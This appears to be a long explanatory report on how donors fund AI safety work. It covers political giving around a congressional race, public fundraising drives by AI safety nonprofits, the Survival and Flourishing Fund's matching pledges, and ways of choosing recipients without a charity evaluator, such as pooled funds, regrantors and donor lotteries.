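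Super PACs also spend on a race to influence politicians outside it. Neyman thought Leading the Future attacked Bores mainly to take credit for his likely defeat and scare other lawmakers away from AI safety. Neyman's contacts in Washington said advisers were already telling members of Congress to avoid the subject. But the attack also lost the network a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman dropped after the race following protests from OpenAI's employees.

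### What $1,000 does in each place

Suppose an engineer is willing to give up $1,000 after tax and can deduct charitable gifts at a 35% rate. She can give a charity $1,538, because the deduction saves her $538. An advocacy group would get $1,000, since she can't deduct that gift. A candidate would get about $960 through ActBlue, which Neyman says charges about 4%.

| | Research charity | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Candidate |
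|---|---|---|---|
| Amount received | $1,538 | $1,000 | $960 |
| What it could pay for | A day and a quarter of a post at Forethought's average cost | Four-fifths of a day of a similar post | About 1.4 votes at Neyman's April price |
| Legal limit | None | None | $3,500 per election |
| Public record of her name | Not usually | Not usually | Yes, above $200 and often below |

The donor would prefer the advocacy group only if a dollar did more than 1.54 times as much good there as at the charity. If her employer matches charitable gifts one for one but not political ones, the charity gets $3,077 for every $1,000 the group would get, and the ratio rises to about three.

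She could also volunteer. Neyman guessed that phone calls and canvassing would win Bores one vote for every five to ten hours. At $700 a vote, that is worth $70–140 an hour, so an engineer who earns $200 an hour would do better to donate, while a student would do better to volunteer. Talking to friends in the district might win a vote an hour.

### Whether advocacy needs the money more than research

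Some donors argue that individuals should switch their giving from AI safety research charities to advocacy groups and candidates, because they think research has plenty of money and will soon have more. US law bars Good Ventures, a private foundation, from funding campaigns and severely restricts its funding of lobbying. Most of the shares Anthropic's employees have pledged will go into donor-advised funds, which can't give to candidates or PACs either. Neyman said he knew of no technical safety group that compared well with Bores's campaign, because billionaires had already funded most of the best research.

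The tax advantage is a fair reply, but it shrinks if donations to research charities displace a large funder's money. A fully displaced dollar does m units of good, the amount done by the large funder's last dollar. If m = 1, the engineer's $1,538 does 1,538 units of good, so the advocacy group has to do more than 1.54 units per dollar to do better. If Anthropic money pushes m down to 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.77.

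It is harder to argue that advocacy as a whole is short of money. Public First says it spent over $63 million on the midterms, and Public First Action received $40 million from Anthropic. But that money funds advocacy for positions Anthropic supports. Groups that want to pause AI development, or regulate Anthropic more strictly than it would like, can't count on it. Research funding is also uneven, and projects that need $50,000 to $200,000 a year can still struggle to find a funder.

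Additional money may also achieve less for the safety side than for the industry. A federal law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, so opponents can block it at any of several points. Leading the Future can lose many races and still get what it wants, whereas Public First needs a broad coalition.

Public opinion may already be putting some of the pressure on Congress that donors would otherwise pay for. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. If he's right, advocates may do more good by helping members write good laws than by paying for more election advertising. Neyman ranked building relationships with sitting members of Congress as the next-best use of money after giving to Bores.

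### Backlash and partisan labels

On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies associated with the super PACs that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Neither had backed him, so he owed them nothing, and his supporters had just seen $27 million of AI money spent in their district. Neyman thinks the attacks on Bores raised his chances by bringing him favourable coverage, and heavy spending by the safety side could help its opponents in the same way.

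Small gifts don't attract this attention unless many come from one place. If a tenth of the roughly 2,650 Anthropic employees who take part in its donation programme each gave a candidate $3,500, the campaign would raise more than $900,000. An opponent could find the donors' employer in the FEC reports and call the recipient Anthropic's candidate. A commenter on Neyman's update suggested that Coefficient Giving give $1 million to help Bores, but later grew less sure because Coefficient Giving's support might turn some critics of AI companies against Bores.

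Taking sides in elections can also make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. Several of the Republicans Public First supported lost, while Democrats won many races by campaigning against the technology industry. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". This hostility to the industry helps Democrats who favour regulation, but they can't reach 60 Senate votes on their own. The Republicans Public First supports include Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. A donor who wants a federal law might do more by giving to one of these Republicans than to another Democrat in a safe seat.

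### Career costs of a public record

A donation to a Democrat could count against someone who later applies for a job in the Trump administration. Neyman wrote that the administration was already using loyalty tests for some roles, and guessed that it also looked at donations. He advised people with a realistic chance of an important federal job not to give to Bores unless they already had a record of donating to Democrats. For most AI safety researchers with no such record, he thought a $250 gift wasn't worth the damage to their job prospects. At his first-day price, $250 would have raised Bores's chances by 0.003 percentage points.

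A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* replied that people in the movement were "far too paranoid" about such risks. He cited JD Vance, who harshly criticised Trump and later became his vice-president. But Vance had a following of his own by then, unlike a junior policy analyst. The analyst can still give to a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies for the same laws, usually without her name becoming public.

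## Public fundraising drives by AI safety nonprofits

Most sizeable US charities have to publish what they raise in a yearly tax filing, and some AI safety groups also publish running totals during public fundraising drives. Most of these drives run through December, when many people decide where to give.

### How a drive works

A drive opens with a long post about what the group did last year, what it plans to do next and what that will cost. Lightcone Infrastructure's post in late 2025 ran to nearly 15,000 words. The group usually states its runway, meaning how long it can operate on the money it already has, and bases its fundraising target on that.

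MIRI (2025) asked for $6 million to bring its reserves to $16 million, or two years of spending. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, which gave it 15 months of runway. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $400,000 to expand and keep 12 months of reserves. Mox, a coworking space for AI safety groups in San Francisco, sought $450,000 for 2026.

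Many appeals have more than one target. MIRI's stretch target was $10 million, which would have let it hire faster. Forethought asked for $2.4 million to maintain its baseline budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. At its average cost per position, the extra $1.5 million would pay for about three more positions for a year and a half. Lightcone's lowest target was $1.4 million. It had less than a month's money in the bank and expected to shut down if it raised less than that. With $2 million it could carry on as before, and it hoped for $3 million.

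The page also shows a running total, which can be misleading. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day of the year. One onlooker had extrapolated from the early pace and predicted about $368,000 by the deadline. MIRI then took months to finish the count, reporting just over $1.6 million in January and later $1.8 million, after adding late cheques, employer matches and grants from donor-advised funds.

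Donors can question nonprofits in the comments on their fundraising posts. When MIRI posted its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, because MIRI had kept much of its research private for fear that others would misuse it. In an earlier Lightcone drive, a commenter asked whether staff had considered halving their salaries, which averaged about $230,000. Lightcone aims to pay about 70% of what its staff could earn in industry. Another commenter wanted to fund Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley, but not the LessWrong forum.

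### What the drives raised

PauseAI and PauseAI US, which are separate organisations, run much smaller drives. In December 2025 PauseAI asked for €21,000 to give ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. PauseAI US appealed to the public in late 2024 after unexpectedly receiving nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) main grant round (Elmore 2024, *AMA*). It raised $100,000, more than a third of what it needed for 2025.

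| Drive | Sought | Raised from donors | Match | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, winter 2024–25 | $3 million | Just over $2 million | — | — |
| PauseAI US, late 2024 | — | $100,000 | — | — |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6 million, including the match | $1.8 million | $1.6 million | About 350 |
| Lightcone, winter 2025–26 | $2 million | At least $1.46 million | Up to $325,000 | — |
| Forethought, from late 2025 | $2.4 million or $3.9 million | — | — | — |
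| PauseAI, December 2025 | €21,000 | €10,608 | Private donors, until Christmas | 46 donations |

A dash means that no figure is available. Lightcone's total for its second drive comes from Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), a donation page on one platform, as of June 2026. It excludes gifts made by other routes. PauseAI's total comes from its donation page in January.

None of the four drives with both a target and a total is known to have reached its main target on time. MIRI raised 57% of its target, including matching funds, and PauseAI raised 51%. Lightcone raised about two-thirds of its target in its first drive and at least 73% in its second. Lightcone did raise more than the $1.4 million it needed to survive.

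The groups mostly set their targets by what they wanted to spend, which is a poor guide to what their supporters can give. In its 2025 drive, MIRI needed $4.4 million from the public. At the average gift of about $5,150, that would have taken some 850 donors, but it had 350, of whom about 50 gave roughly $5,000 or more. Soares (2015), then MIRI's director, reported $631,957 from 263 donors in that year's summer drive. Ten years later the average gift had more than doubled, but the number of donors had risen by only a third.

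MIRI's drive was its first in six years, and the gap probably hurt it. MIRI also blamed a fall in cryptocurrency prices, since some of its past supporters had made their money in cryptocurrency. The 155 returning donors gave an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors about $3,500. By contrast, Longview's public fund raised only $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each.

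In January a single rich donor offered the last $2.9 million of MIRI's $6 million fundraising goal, and Moskovitz then gave $10 million. Together they gave seven times as much as the 350 donors in the drive. Forethought's public appeal may depend even more on rich donors, because Longview and Coefficient Giving both recommend Forethought to people they advise.

Even a modest target can be missed, as PauseAI's was, but a shortfall matters less when a group can scale down its spending. With half the money, PauseAI can pay five volunteers. Groups can also make up a shortfall later. Lightcone sought $3 million in its 2024 drive because two $1 million yearly interest payments on Lighthaven's mortgage fell due together. The drive ended about $1 million short, but donations over the rest of the year covered Lightcone's costs.

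### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund matches gifts

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges, which are grants that a nonprofit can collect only by raising money from others. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 29 of them, worth $8.83 million in total and paid by Jaan Tallinn. The nonprofits chose their own matching rates, from 25 cents to $3 for each dollar raised, and most chose one for one. Together they would need to raise about $15.4 million in outside donations to collect the full amount.

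Nonprofits have a reason to accept these terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that SFF's software raises the evaluators' ratings of applicants who ask for a match. It multiplies the ratings by the ratio of the estimated good done by the grant and the outside donations it attributes to the match to the estimated good done by the grant alone. If a $100,000 pledge is expected to attract $100,000 that is just as useful, the ratings double.

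Matching pledges can lead donors and funders to count the same money twice. A donor who gives MIRI $1,000 may believe she caused SFF to give another $1,000, while SFF counts her $1,000 as a result of its pledge. Together they claim credit for $4,000, although they gave only $2,000.

SFF's rules make it even harder to tell which gifts the match caused. A gift counts if the money arrives between SFF's announcement and the deadline, even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or has never heard of the match. One person who had sold OpenAI shares gave Lightcone $100,000 in 2025 without knowing about the match, and SFF matched it. Gifts from foundations and companies also count, but Tallinn's own money doesn't.

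The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) promised FAR.AI up to $719,000, at 25 cents for each dollar of outside donations. Claiming all of it takes about $2.9 million, and FAR.AI had commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, so it could claim the whole match without public donations. METR needed $428,000 to claim a match of the same size and has announced $71 million in new commitments. The match is therefore not a reason to give $1,000 to either group, unless the group had asked SFF not to count money from its big funders.

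The match can matter much more to a small group. SFF pays out only when a group has earned at least $10,000 in matching funds in a quarter. Modeling Cooperation, which builds tools for studying competition between AI developers, had a one-for-one match of up to $26,000. If it had raised $9,500 in a quarter, another $500 would have brought in $10,000 from SFF. A $500 gift when it had raised only $3,000 would have brought in nothing unless other donors gave enough to reach the minimum. Donations beyond $26,000 would not have been matched.

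When AI Safety Camp advertised its donation match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), $50,000 of the $110,000 was still unclaimed, and the deadline was 31 March 2026. To have a gift matched, donors had to email a receipt and agree that SFF could contact them. If the camp was unlikely to raise enough to claim the rest, almost every extra dollar donated brought in another dollar from SFF.

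### Whether MIRI's donors unlocked anything

SFF's pledge to MIRI and an earlier award that MIRI also had to match totaled $1,607,000. MIRI's final count of donations was $1,802,437, about $195,000 more than the match required. On those figures, any one donor who gave less than that surplus could have given nothing without reducing the amount MIRI received from SFF.

The margin may have been much smaller. Under SFF's rules, money has to arrive by the deadline, and much of what MIRI added to its count after January arrived after that. If the eligible total was just over $1.6 million, a $20,000 gift could have brought in nearly $20,000 from SFF.

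A donor on 20 December couldn't know any of this and could only estimate the chance that the match would go unfilled. If she put it at 50%, her dollar would bring in an average of 50 cents of matching money (d = 0.5 in the formula from the section on displacement, where V is the good one donated dollar does). If a dollar did 1.5 units of good at MIRI and 1 unit in Tallinn's other grants, V would be 1.75. It would be 2 if the match were sure to go unfilled without her, and 1.5 if it were sure to fill. A donor who read "doubled" literally would get 3, because she would leave out the good the matching dollar would have done in Tallinn's other grants.

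Lightcone's match mattered less, even if donors didn't fill it. SFF had listed it at $500,000 and 25 cents on the dollar, but Lightcone advertised 12.5 cents on the dollar for up to $2.6 million. With the same made-up values, the 12.5-cent match raises V only from 1.5 to 1.56.

In January, an anonymous donor offered MIRI roughly what was still missing from the $6 million. If that person would have filled whatever gap remained, a $1,000 gift in December saved that person $1,000 and left MIRI with the same total. December donors could not have counted on this, though, because MIRI had said it didn't know how much support to expect.

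Matches from private donors are harder to assess than SFF's because the terms are rarely public. PauseAI said "generous donors" would match gifts until Christmas but didn't say at what rate or up to what limit. People who care enough about PauseAI to offer a match may well give it the money whether or not others donate. A donor can ask the nonprofit what happened to unclaimed matching money in earlier years. If the matcher always paid the full amount, even when other donations fell short, the match only advertised a gift that was already certain.

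### Whether matches attract more donations

A match can persuade other people to give. In 2007 the economists Dean Karlan and John List published an experiment in which a US nonprofit sent fundraising letters to more than 50,000 past donors, some with a matching offer and some without. The offer raised donations per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself. Offering $2 or $3 for each dollar worked no better than offering $1.

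If MIRI's match had the same effect, it brought in about $290,000 of the $1.8 million, far less than the full amount that could be attributed to it under SFF's calculation. The comparison is loose because MIRI's donors give thousands of dollars and many follow its work closely. They might care less about a match than people answering a letter do, or they might care more because they work out how it affects MIRI's budget.

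Another experiment suggests that a match isn't the best way to use a large gift. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul tested fundraising letters to customers of the Bavarian State Opera. People gave more when told that a rich donor had already committed a large sum than when offered that sum as a match. SFF might therefore attract as many donations to a group by announcing an ordinary grant, and the group wouldn't risk losing the money.

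A match may also be a signal, because donors assume that somebody has checked the group. SFF does have evaluators, but its process favours projects that at least one of them is excited about over projects that all of them like. Evaluators in SFF's Freedom Track, which looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, recommended $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. The remaining $46,000 came from the main track, where two of the six evaluators were MIRI's chief executive and its president.

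The programme continues in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give away $20–40 million this year, and planned to announce its main round in September and its themed rounds by the end of November, so nonprofits may advertise new matches this December. Grants from donor-advised funds count only if they reach the nonprofit by the deadline, so donors using these funds may need to start early.

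### Donation elections

The Effective Altruism Forum has also run donation elections, in which users pay into a shared pot and vote on which charities receive it. A vote only affects how the pot is divided, so it matters if the voter's choice would use the money better than the likely winners.

PauseAI US campaigned for votes in the 2024 election and said it was ahead of every other group working on AI risk. It contrasted itself with the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund, which it said would survive without the prize. Elmore, who was doing all of PauseAI US's fundraising herself, argued that money from individuals had helped the group last long enough to apply for large grants.

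The money at stake in a donation election may not be worth much campaigning. If a campaign raised a group's share of a $30,000 pot by ten percentage points, the group would gain $3,000. An election may still introduce a little-known group to people who will give to it directly. In another small appeal, PauseAI US raised $6,375 from nine people toward a $10,000 goal for software to help supporters call their representatives in Congress.

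## How donors decide where to give without a charity evaluator

Donors to AI safety have no independent ranking of groups to check fundraising appeals against. Donors to global health can use GiveWell, which estimates what each of its recommended charities achieves per dollar and publishes the calculations. Several people have tried to do something similar for AI safety, but none has produced a ranking that other donors rely on.

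### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell can compare a malaria charity with a vitamin programme because both prevent deaths, and researchers can measure deaths within a few years. AI safety has no such agreed outcome. In *Is there an AI safety GiveWell*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked for estimates such as how much a $10 million donation to a particular group would lower the risk of extinction by 2035. People in the field replied that an evaluator would have to make up most of the inputs, and that different guesses would give very different answers. One of them had built a rough model of AnimalHarmBench, a test of whether AI models' answers encourage harm to animals. Someone who knew the project then said it had cost about a tenth of what the model assumed, even though cost is normally the easiest input to get right.

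Results also come late. A bed net protects a child this year, but a research grant may take ten years to matter, and if no AI catastrophe happens, nobody will know which grants helped to prevent it. It is also hard to judge a grantmaker by a few years of results, because managers of pooled funds expect most early-stage grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest. A good fund can therefore look bad for years, while a bad one can look good because of a single lucky grant.

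Some of the evidence is private. MIRI kept much of its research secret for years, funders leave sensitive grants out of their public lists, and Coefficient Giving publishes little about why it turns groups down.

The people best able to judge a project have often worked with its staff or compete with it for money. Giving What We Can reviewed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023 after proposing the fund and writing its publicity. It disclosed this conflict of interest but had no obvious way to avoid it.

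Finally, donors disagree about what would help. Someone who thinks only a halt to AI development can prevent disaster will rank PauseAI above a research lab, and data about either group won't settle that disagreement. One contributor to the thread suggested making a separate set of estimates for each worldview. Nobody has done this, but it seems more achievable than a single ranking.

### What happened when people tried

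A reviewer writing as Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research and the charities behind it until 2021. It covered what each group had produced but gave no figure for impact. In 2021, Nuño Sempere built cost-effectiveness models of groups concerned with the long-term future. Manifund later published an analysis of AI safety YouTube channels by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen. These channels are easier to evaluate because people can at least count their viewers.

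Manifund made a broader attempt in May 2025 with *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*. The writer spent about 20 hours on the problem, soon gave up on covering more than 50 organisations, and narrowed the list to 13 nonprofits working on ways to make very advanced AI systems safe. Six of them were publicly asking for donations, but the writer could not rank even those. One difficulty was that other funders might already have rejected a group, and funders seldom publish their reasons. The head of one advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had rejected said he didn't know what criteria it used.

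In August 2026 an employee of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, tried another method. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, the company's software estimated how likely each of 18 projects was to achieve a particular success by the end of 2028, first with no grant from the donor and then with the full amount the project wanted. The comparison matters because a donor picks projects she expects to do well, so a high chance of success doesn't show that her money caused it. Four of the results look like this:

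| Group | Success by the end of 2028 | Amount wanted | Chance without the grant | Chance with it | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | $5,000 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | $196,000 |
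| Forethought | Two official documents cite its research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | $322,000 |

The last column shows why the method can't yet rank charities. AI Safety Camp looks 60 times as cost-effective as Forethought, but only because its success means two safety groups adopting a project, a much smaller achievement than two governments acting on Forethought's research. The numbers are more useful for judging a single group. If the forecast barely changes with the grant, as with Timaeus, the donor should ask what her money would add.

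Giving What We Can rates the evaluators and funds that choose charities, which avoids the problem of rating the charities itself. This works well where the evaluators publish their models. One evaluator, the Happier Lives Institute, compares charities by their effect on people's life satisfaction. In its 2025 round, Giving What We Can recalculated one of the institute's estimates with the institute's own newer assumptions, and the Against Malaria Foundation came out roughly level with the charities that the institute recommended instead. Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the institute yet.

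Giving What We Can has nothing comparable to GiveWell for AI safety. Its 2023 reviews found solid grantmaking processes at Longview, but the reviewers had limited access to information and little expertise of their own. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* includes the endorsement "We don't know of any clearly better alternative donation option". That is a reasonable basis for a recommendation, but much weaker than GiveWell's.

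Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators that work on catastrophic risks in 2026, and only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for review, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Reviews of AI funds should follow in early 2027, and Giving What We Can accepts that they may all fail.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund takes the least effort. The donor spends a few minutes on a donation page, and a manager chooses the grants. EA Funds argues that most people will do more good through a fund than on their own, because fund managers hear about projects too new or obscure to have a public profile, and because the fund does the checks and paperwork once rather than once per donor. EA Funds makes an exception for people who know the field well.

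EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totaling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000 each. Its managers stepped down in August 2026 because they wanted to do other work and found the legal constraints tiring. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they didn't pass the name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and their successors hadn't earned it. Donors should attribute any fund's track record to its managers and shouldn't count it in the fund's favor after they leave.

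The account still held about $3.7 million, roughly a year of grants at the fund's average pace. The old managers are distributing three-quarters of it, and the rest went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin, who used to lead AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. Its grants are typically under $150,000, and he expects replies to be slow in the first months. The new fund has promised to publish its first public report before the end of 2026. Until then, donors are relying on Lundin's earlier work, which was mostly private.

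Some of the old managers also make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund and shared most of its staff. The newer fund is still active and joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. A donor who wants the old team's judgement can get some of it there, but the two funds were never independent. The *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* page on the donation site Every.org lists Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs Lightcone Commons, as the fund's host.

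Longview stopped accepting donations to the Emerging Challenges Fund in September. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million in four years, with money from over 2,000 people. Running it well took sustained attention, and Longview decided it was better at advising major donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. The decision makes sense because Longview moves far more money through those donors, but it shows that a fund for ordinary donors can close even when nothing has gone wrong with its grants.

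Longview suggested that its donors try Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund instead. That fund used to pass its money to the two funds that were closing, so it is now holding donations received after September until it finishes its reviews, except for a share that may go to nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can expects normal quarterly grants to resume in the second quarter of 2027, so money given in October may take more than half a year to reach an AI safety group.

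Two other funds support some of the same kinds of work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has a fund for global catastrophic risks, so donations to it may go to risks other than AI. The fund directed more than $1 million to AI projects in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. The German platform Effektiv Spenden had launched an AI safety fund by the end of 2024. A donor considering it now should ask who picks the grants and when they last made one.

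### Regrantors

Donors who give through a regrantor on Manifund choose a person instead of an institution to decide where their money goes. Manifund asks for 5% towards its own costs, and money can reach the recipient within days. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Donors can back the whole programme or one regrantor, or suggest a new regrantor.

Manifund's main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows about a few good opportunities that others have missed. In October 2023, for example, Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. Long founded the nonprofit Eleos AI a year later, and it has raised more than $2 million. Manifund chose this example, like Timaeus, after it had succeeded.

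Donors can at least read the regrantors' reasons, because Manifund lists each grant with the regrantor's comment. When Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who blog about AI, he wrote that it had fallen through the gaps between funders, so he wasn't worried that others had seen it and said no. It is right to check whether other funders have already rejected a project. But regrantors do this work in their spare time, often fund people they know, and can run out of good ideas.

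### Donor circles and lotteries

In a donor circle, several people share the research and usually decide together. The main burden on members is time, and a decision takes as long as the slowest member needs. Most formal circles are too expensive for small donors. Those run by Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, typically ask members for $10,000 to $100,000 and focus mostly on causes other than AI safety. An informal group of friends can do the same with less money, but it can end up favouring whichever project its most talkative member likes.

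A donor lottery solves the research problem differently. Suppose the prize is the right to direct $200,000. A donor who puts in $2,000 has a 1% chance of winning, so on average she still directs $2,000. She does the research only if she wins, when she has enough money to direct to make weeks of work worthwhile. *Donor lotteries* credits the idea to Carl Shulman, who described it in 2016 and ran the first one with Paul Christiano early the next year. In January 2023, two donors won the right to allocate $2 million.

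Giving What We Can has since dropped its donor lottery (*GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*). The last one had a $200,000 prize, but only 21 donors entered, and they put in a total of $108,578. Nobody seems to have organised a replacement, although any group whose members trust one another could do so if they found a charity to hold the money.

Even a well-run donor lottery can lead to worse grants than its entrants would have made separately. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* pointed out that one winner will probably fund fewer groups than many separate donors would, and may choose badly. The sponsoring charity must also approve the winner's choice, which can rule out grants to individuals or companies.

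### Guides and research of one's own

Published guides are free to read, but they go out of date. *Donation guide* (2025) bases its advice on how much time a donor has. It recommends a fund or a lottery for anyone with less than an hour. It suggests that donors with up to 50 hours might find something good themselves, and that those with more time can look for projects that big grantmakers miss because they have less time per dollar. The division is sensible, but the guide dates from June 2025, so its description of the field as short of money and its listing of the lottery as an option may be out of date.

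Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, has published guides that assess nonprofits one by one. Unlike a list of recommended charities, the guides explain why a knowledgeable person likes or doubts each group, but they also reflect one person's view of what AI safety needs. Readers need to recheck each group's finances, because a group may receive a large grant soon after a guide is published.

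Donors who do their own research have to decide how much weight to give large funders' decisions. In the discussion of *Where I am donating in 2024*, Dickens called an Open Philanthropy grant weak to moderate evidence in a group's favour. That seems about right when a donor can examine the group's work herself, but for a technical project she can't follow, the grant may be the best evidence she has.

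### One donor's choices

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, first sold some of his shares in the company in 2025 and published what he did with the money. By then he had directed about $460,000, including $100,000 from his budget as a Manifund regrantor.

| Recipient | Amount | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $100,000 | He respects Oliver Habryka's thinking and judgement |
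| Sahil, for research at groundless.ai | $100,000 | Their conversations had given him many ideas |
| Apart Research (Manifund's money) | $100,000 | Its hackathons let people try AI safety research |
| Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group | $50,000 | He respects Jan Kulveit's philosophical and technical thinking |
| Janus, who experiments with AI models | $50,000 | Creative work that might change how people understand AI |
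| *Inference* magazine | About $25,000 | A public debate on whether AI progress could suddenly speed up |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $20,000 | Conferences on the theory of how intelligent agents work |
| *Palladium* magazine | $15,000 | Good thinking about politics on a small budget |

He based the four largest gifts from his own money, $300,000 of $360,000, mostly on his opinion of particular people. He had talked with most of them about research. His list contains no estimate of impact per dollar.

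Ngo had made some gifts because he thought the AI safety community as a whole ought to make them, and he later regretted those gifts. He would now give Apart perhaps $50,000 and wouldn't fund the debate. He concluded that a donor with a small share of the field's money and unusual opinions should bet on those opinions, and he planned to spend most of his next year's donations on research assistants for himself.

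This approach suits someone who has worked in the field for years, but it would be a poor one to copy, because a stranger who funds the same people can rely only on Ngo's judgment of their talent. Researchers who use it may also end up funding the people they enjoy talking to. Ngo advised people not to donate at all until they had a few million dollars, because he wanted people with influence to feel secure. Few donors would accept that threshold, and a commenter objected that it excludes almost everyone, even in rich countries.

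### How many hours a gift is worth

Research pays for itself if it improves the gift by more than the donor's time is worth. Suppose the alternative is a pooled fund, and that unlimited research would let a donor do 30% better than the fund. Suppose also that she would get half of that improvement in her first 20 hours, with less from each hour after that. If she gives G dollars and spends h hours, the research adds:

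G × 30% × h / (h + 20)

She should stop when another hour would add less than her time is worth. If that is w dollars an hour, the best number of hours is:

h = √(6G / w) − 20

When the result is negative, she should do no research.

| Gift | Time worth $200 an hour | Time worth $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| $75,000 | 27 hours | 75 hours |
| $200,000 | 57 hours | 135 hours |

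For the $2,000 donor, the first hour of research adds only about $30 of value. It would be worth her time only if she gave more than $13,000, or more than $3,300 if she valued her time at $50 an hour, so she should choose quickly. The Transformative AI Fund suits her if she is willing to trust a new manager. If she would rather see a track record first, she can skim a few regrantors' past grants and pay $100 of her gift towards Manifund's costs.

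A donor with $2,000 to give would benefit from a donor lottery if someone ran one. She would have a 1% chance of turning her $2,000 into $200,000. If she won, 57 hours of research would add about $33,000 after subtracting the cost of the time. Averaged over winning and losing, the gain is $330, or about a sixth of her gift.

For the donor with $75,000, 27 hours of research costs $5,400 of her time and improves the gift by about $13,000. In that time she can read recent grant reports, interview five or six groups and speak to outsiders who know their work. She should ask the groups how their main funder would react to her gift. If a large funder would cut its own grants by half of what she gives, her choice of charity matters only half as much, and 14 hours would be enough. If what she learns stays useful for three years of equal gifts, 62 hours in total would be worthwhile. If five such donors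 formed a giving circle, they could justify spending 86 hours between them, or about 17 each.

How much research is worthwhile depends on how fast the donor learns, and the Manifund attempt is discouraging because its writer couldn't rank six groups after 20 hours. If it took 100 hours rather than 20 to get half of the improvement, a $75,000 gift would justify only six hours of research. In that case, a donor who doesn't know the field should mostly delegate, while one who works in it has already done much of the learning and should use it, even for a $2,000 gift.

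The $75,000 donor can delegate in ways the smaller donor can't. Her money would nearly double a regrantor's usual starting budget of $100,000. She can also join Lightcone Commons, where each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. It would charge her a 5% fee of $3,750 on top of $75,000 of grants. Longview's private funds have a $100,000 minimum, which is a little beyond her budget, but the research group Rethink Priorities has been piloting personal advice for individual donors.

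### When everyone trusts the same people

A donor who delegates relies on someone else's knowledge, and several recommendations from people who share the same knowledge are worth little more than one. Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each adviser is twice as likely to recommend a good project as a bad one. One recommendation raises the chance that the project is good to 67%, and five independent recommendations raise it to 97%. But if four of the five advisers trusted the first, the chance is still 67%.

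Five regrantors gave Forethought $365,000 between them, about 18% of what the programme had deployed for 2025. Nanda gave $200,000 of this and Ethan Perez of Anthropic gave $100,000. Longview and Coefficient Giving also recommend it to donors. Forethought may well deserve this support, and Perez wrote that its work had given him several new areas to research, which is direct evidence that it does. But a donor who hears three advisers recommend Forethought can't tell how many of them reached that view on their own.

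The same few people also appear at several funds. Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, runs Lightcone Commons and leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which also raises donations. When the Long-Term Future Fund sent money through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement replied that the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. Hardly any grantmakers at the main AI safety funders seem to have made grants outside effective altruism, so they may have similar blind spots.

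Deferring to full-time grantmakers still makes sense for most donors. They have read thousands of applications, and a newcomer who ignores them will mostly find the groups with the best publicity. But grantmakers can all miss the same things. In EA Funds' closing announcement, the outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that grantmakers rarely have deep knowledge of an area unless they had already worked in it for years, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others look down on.

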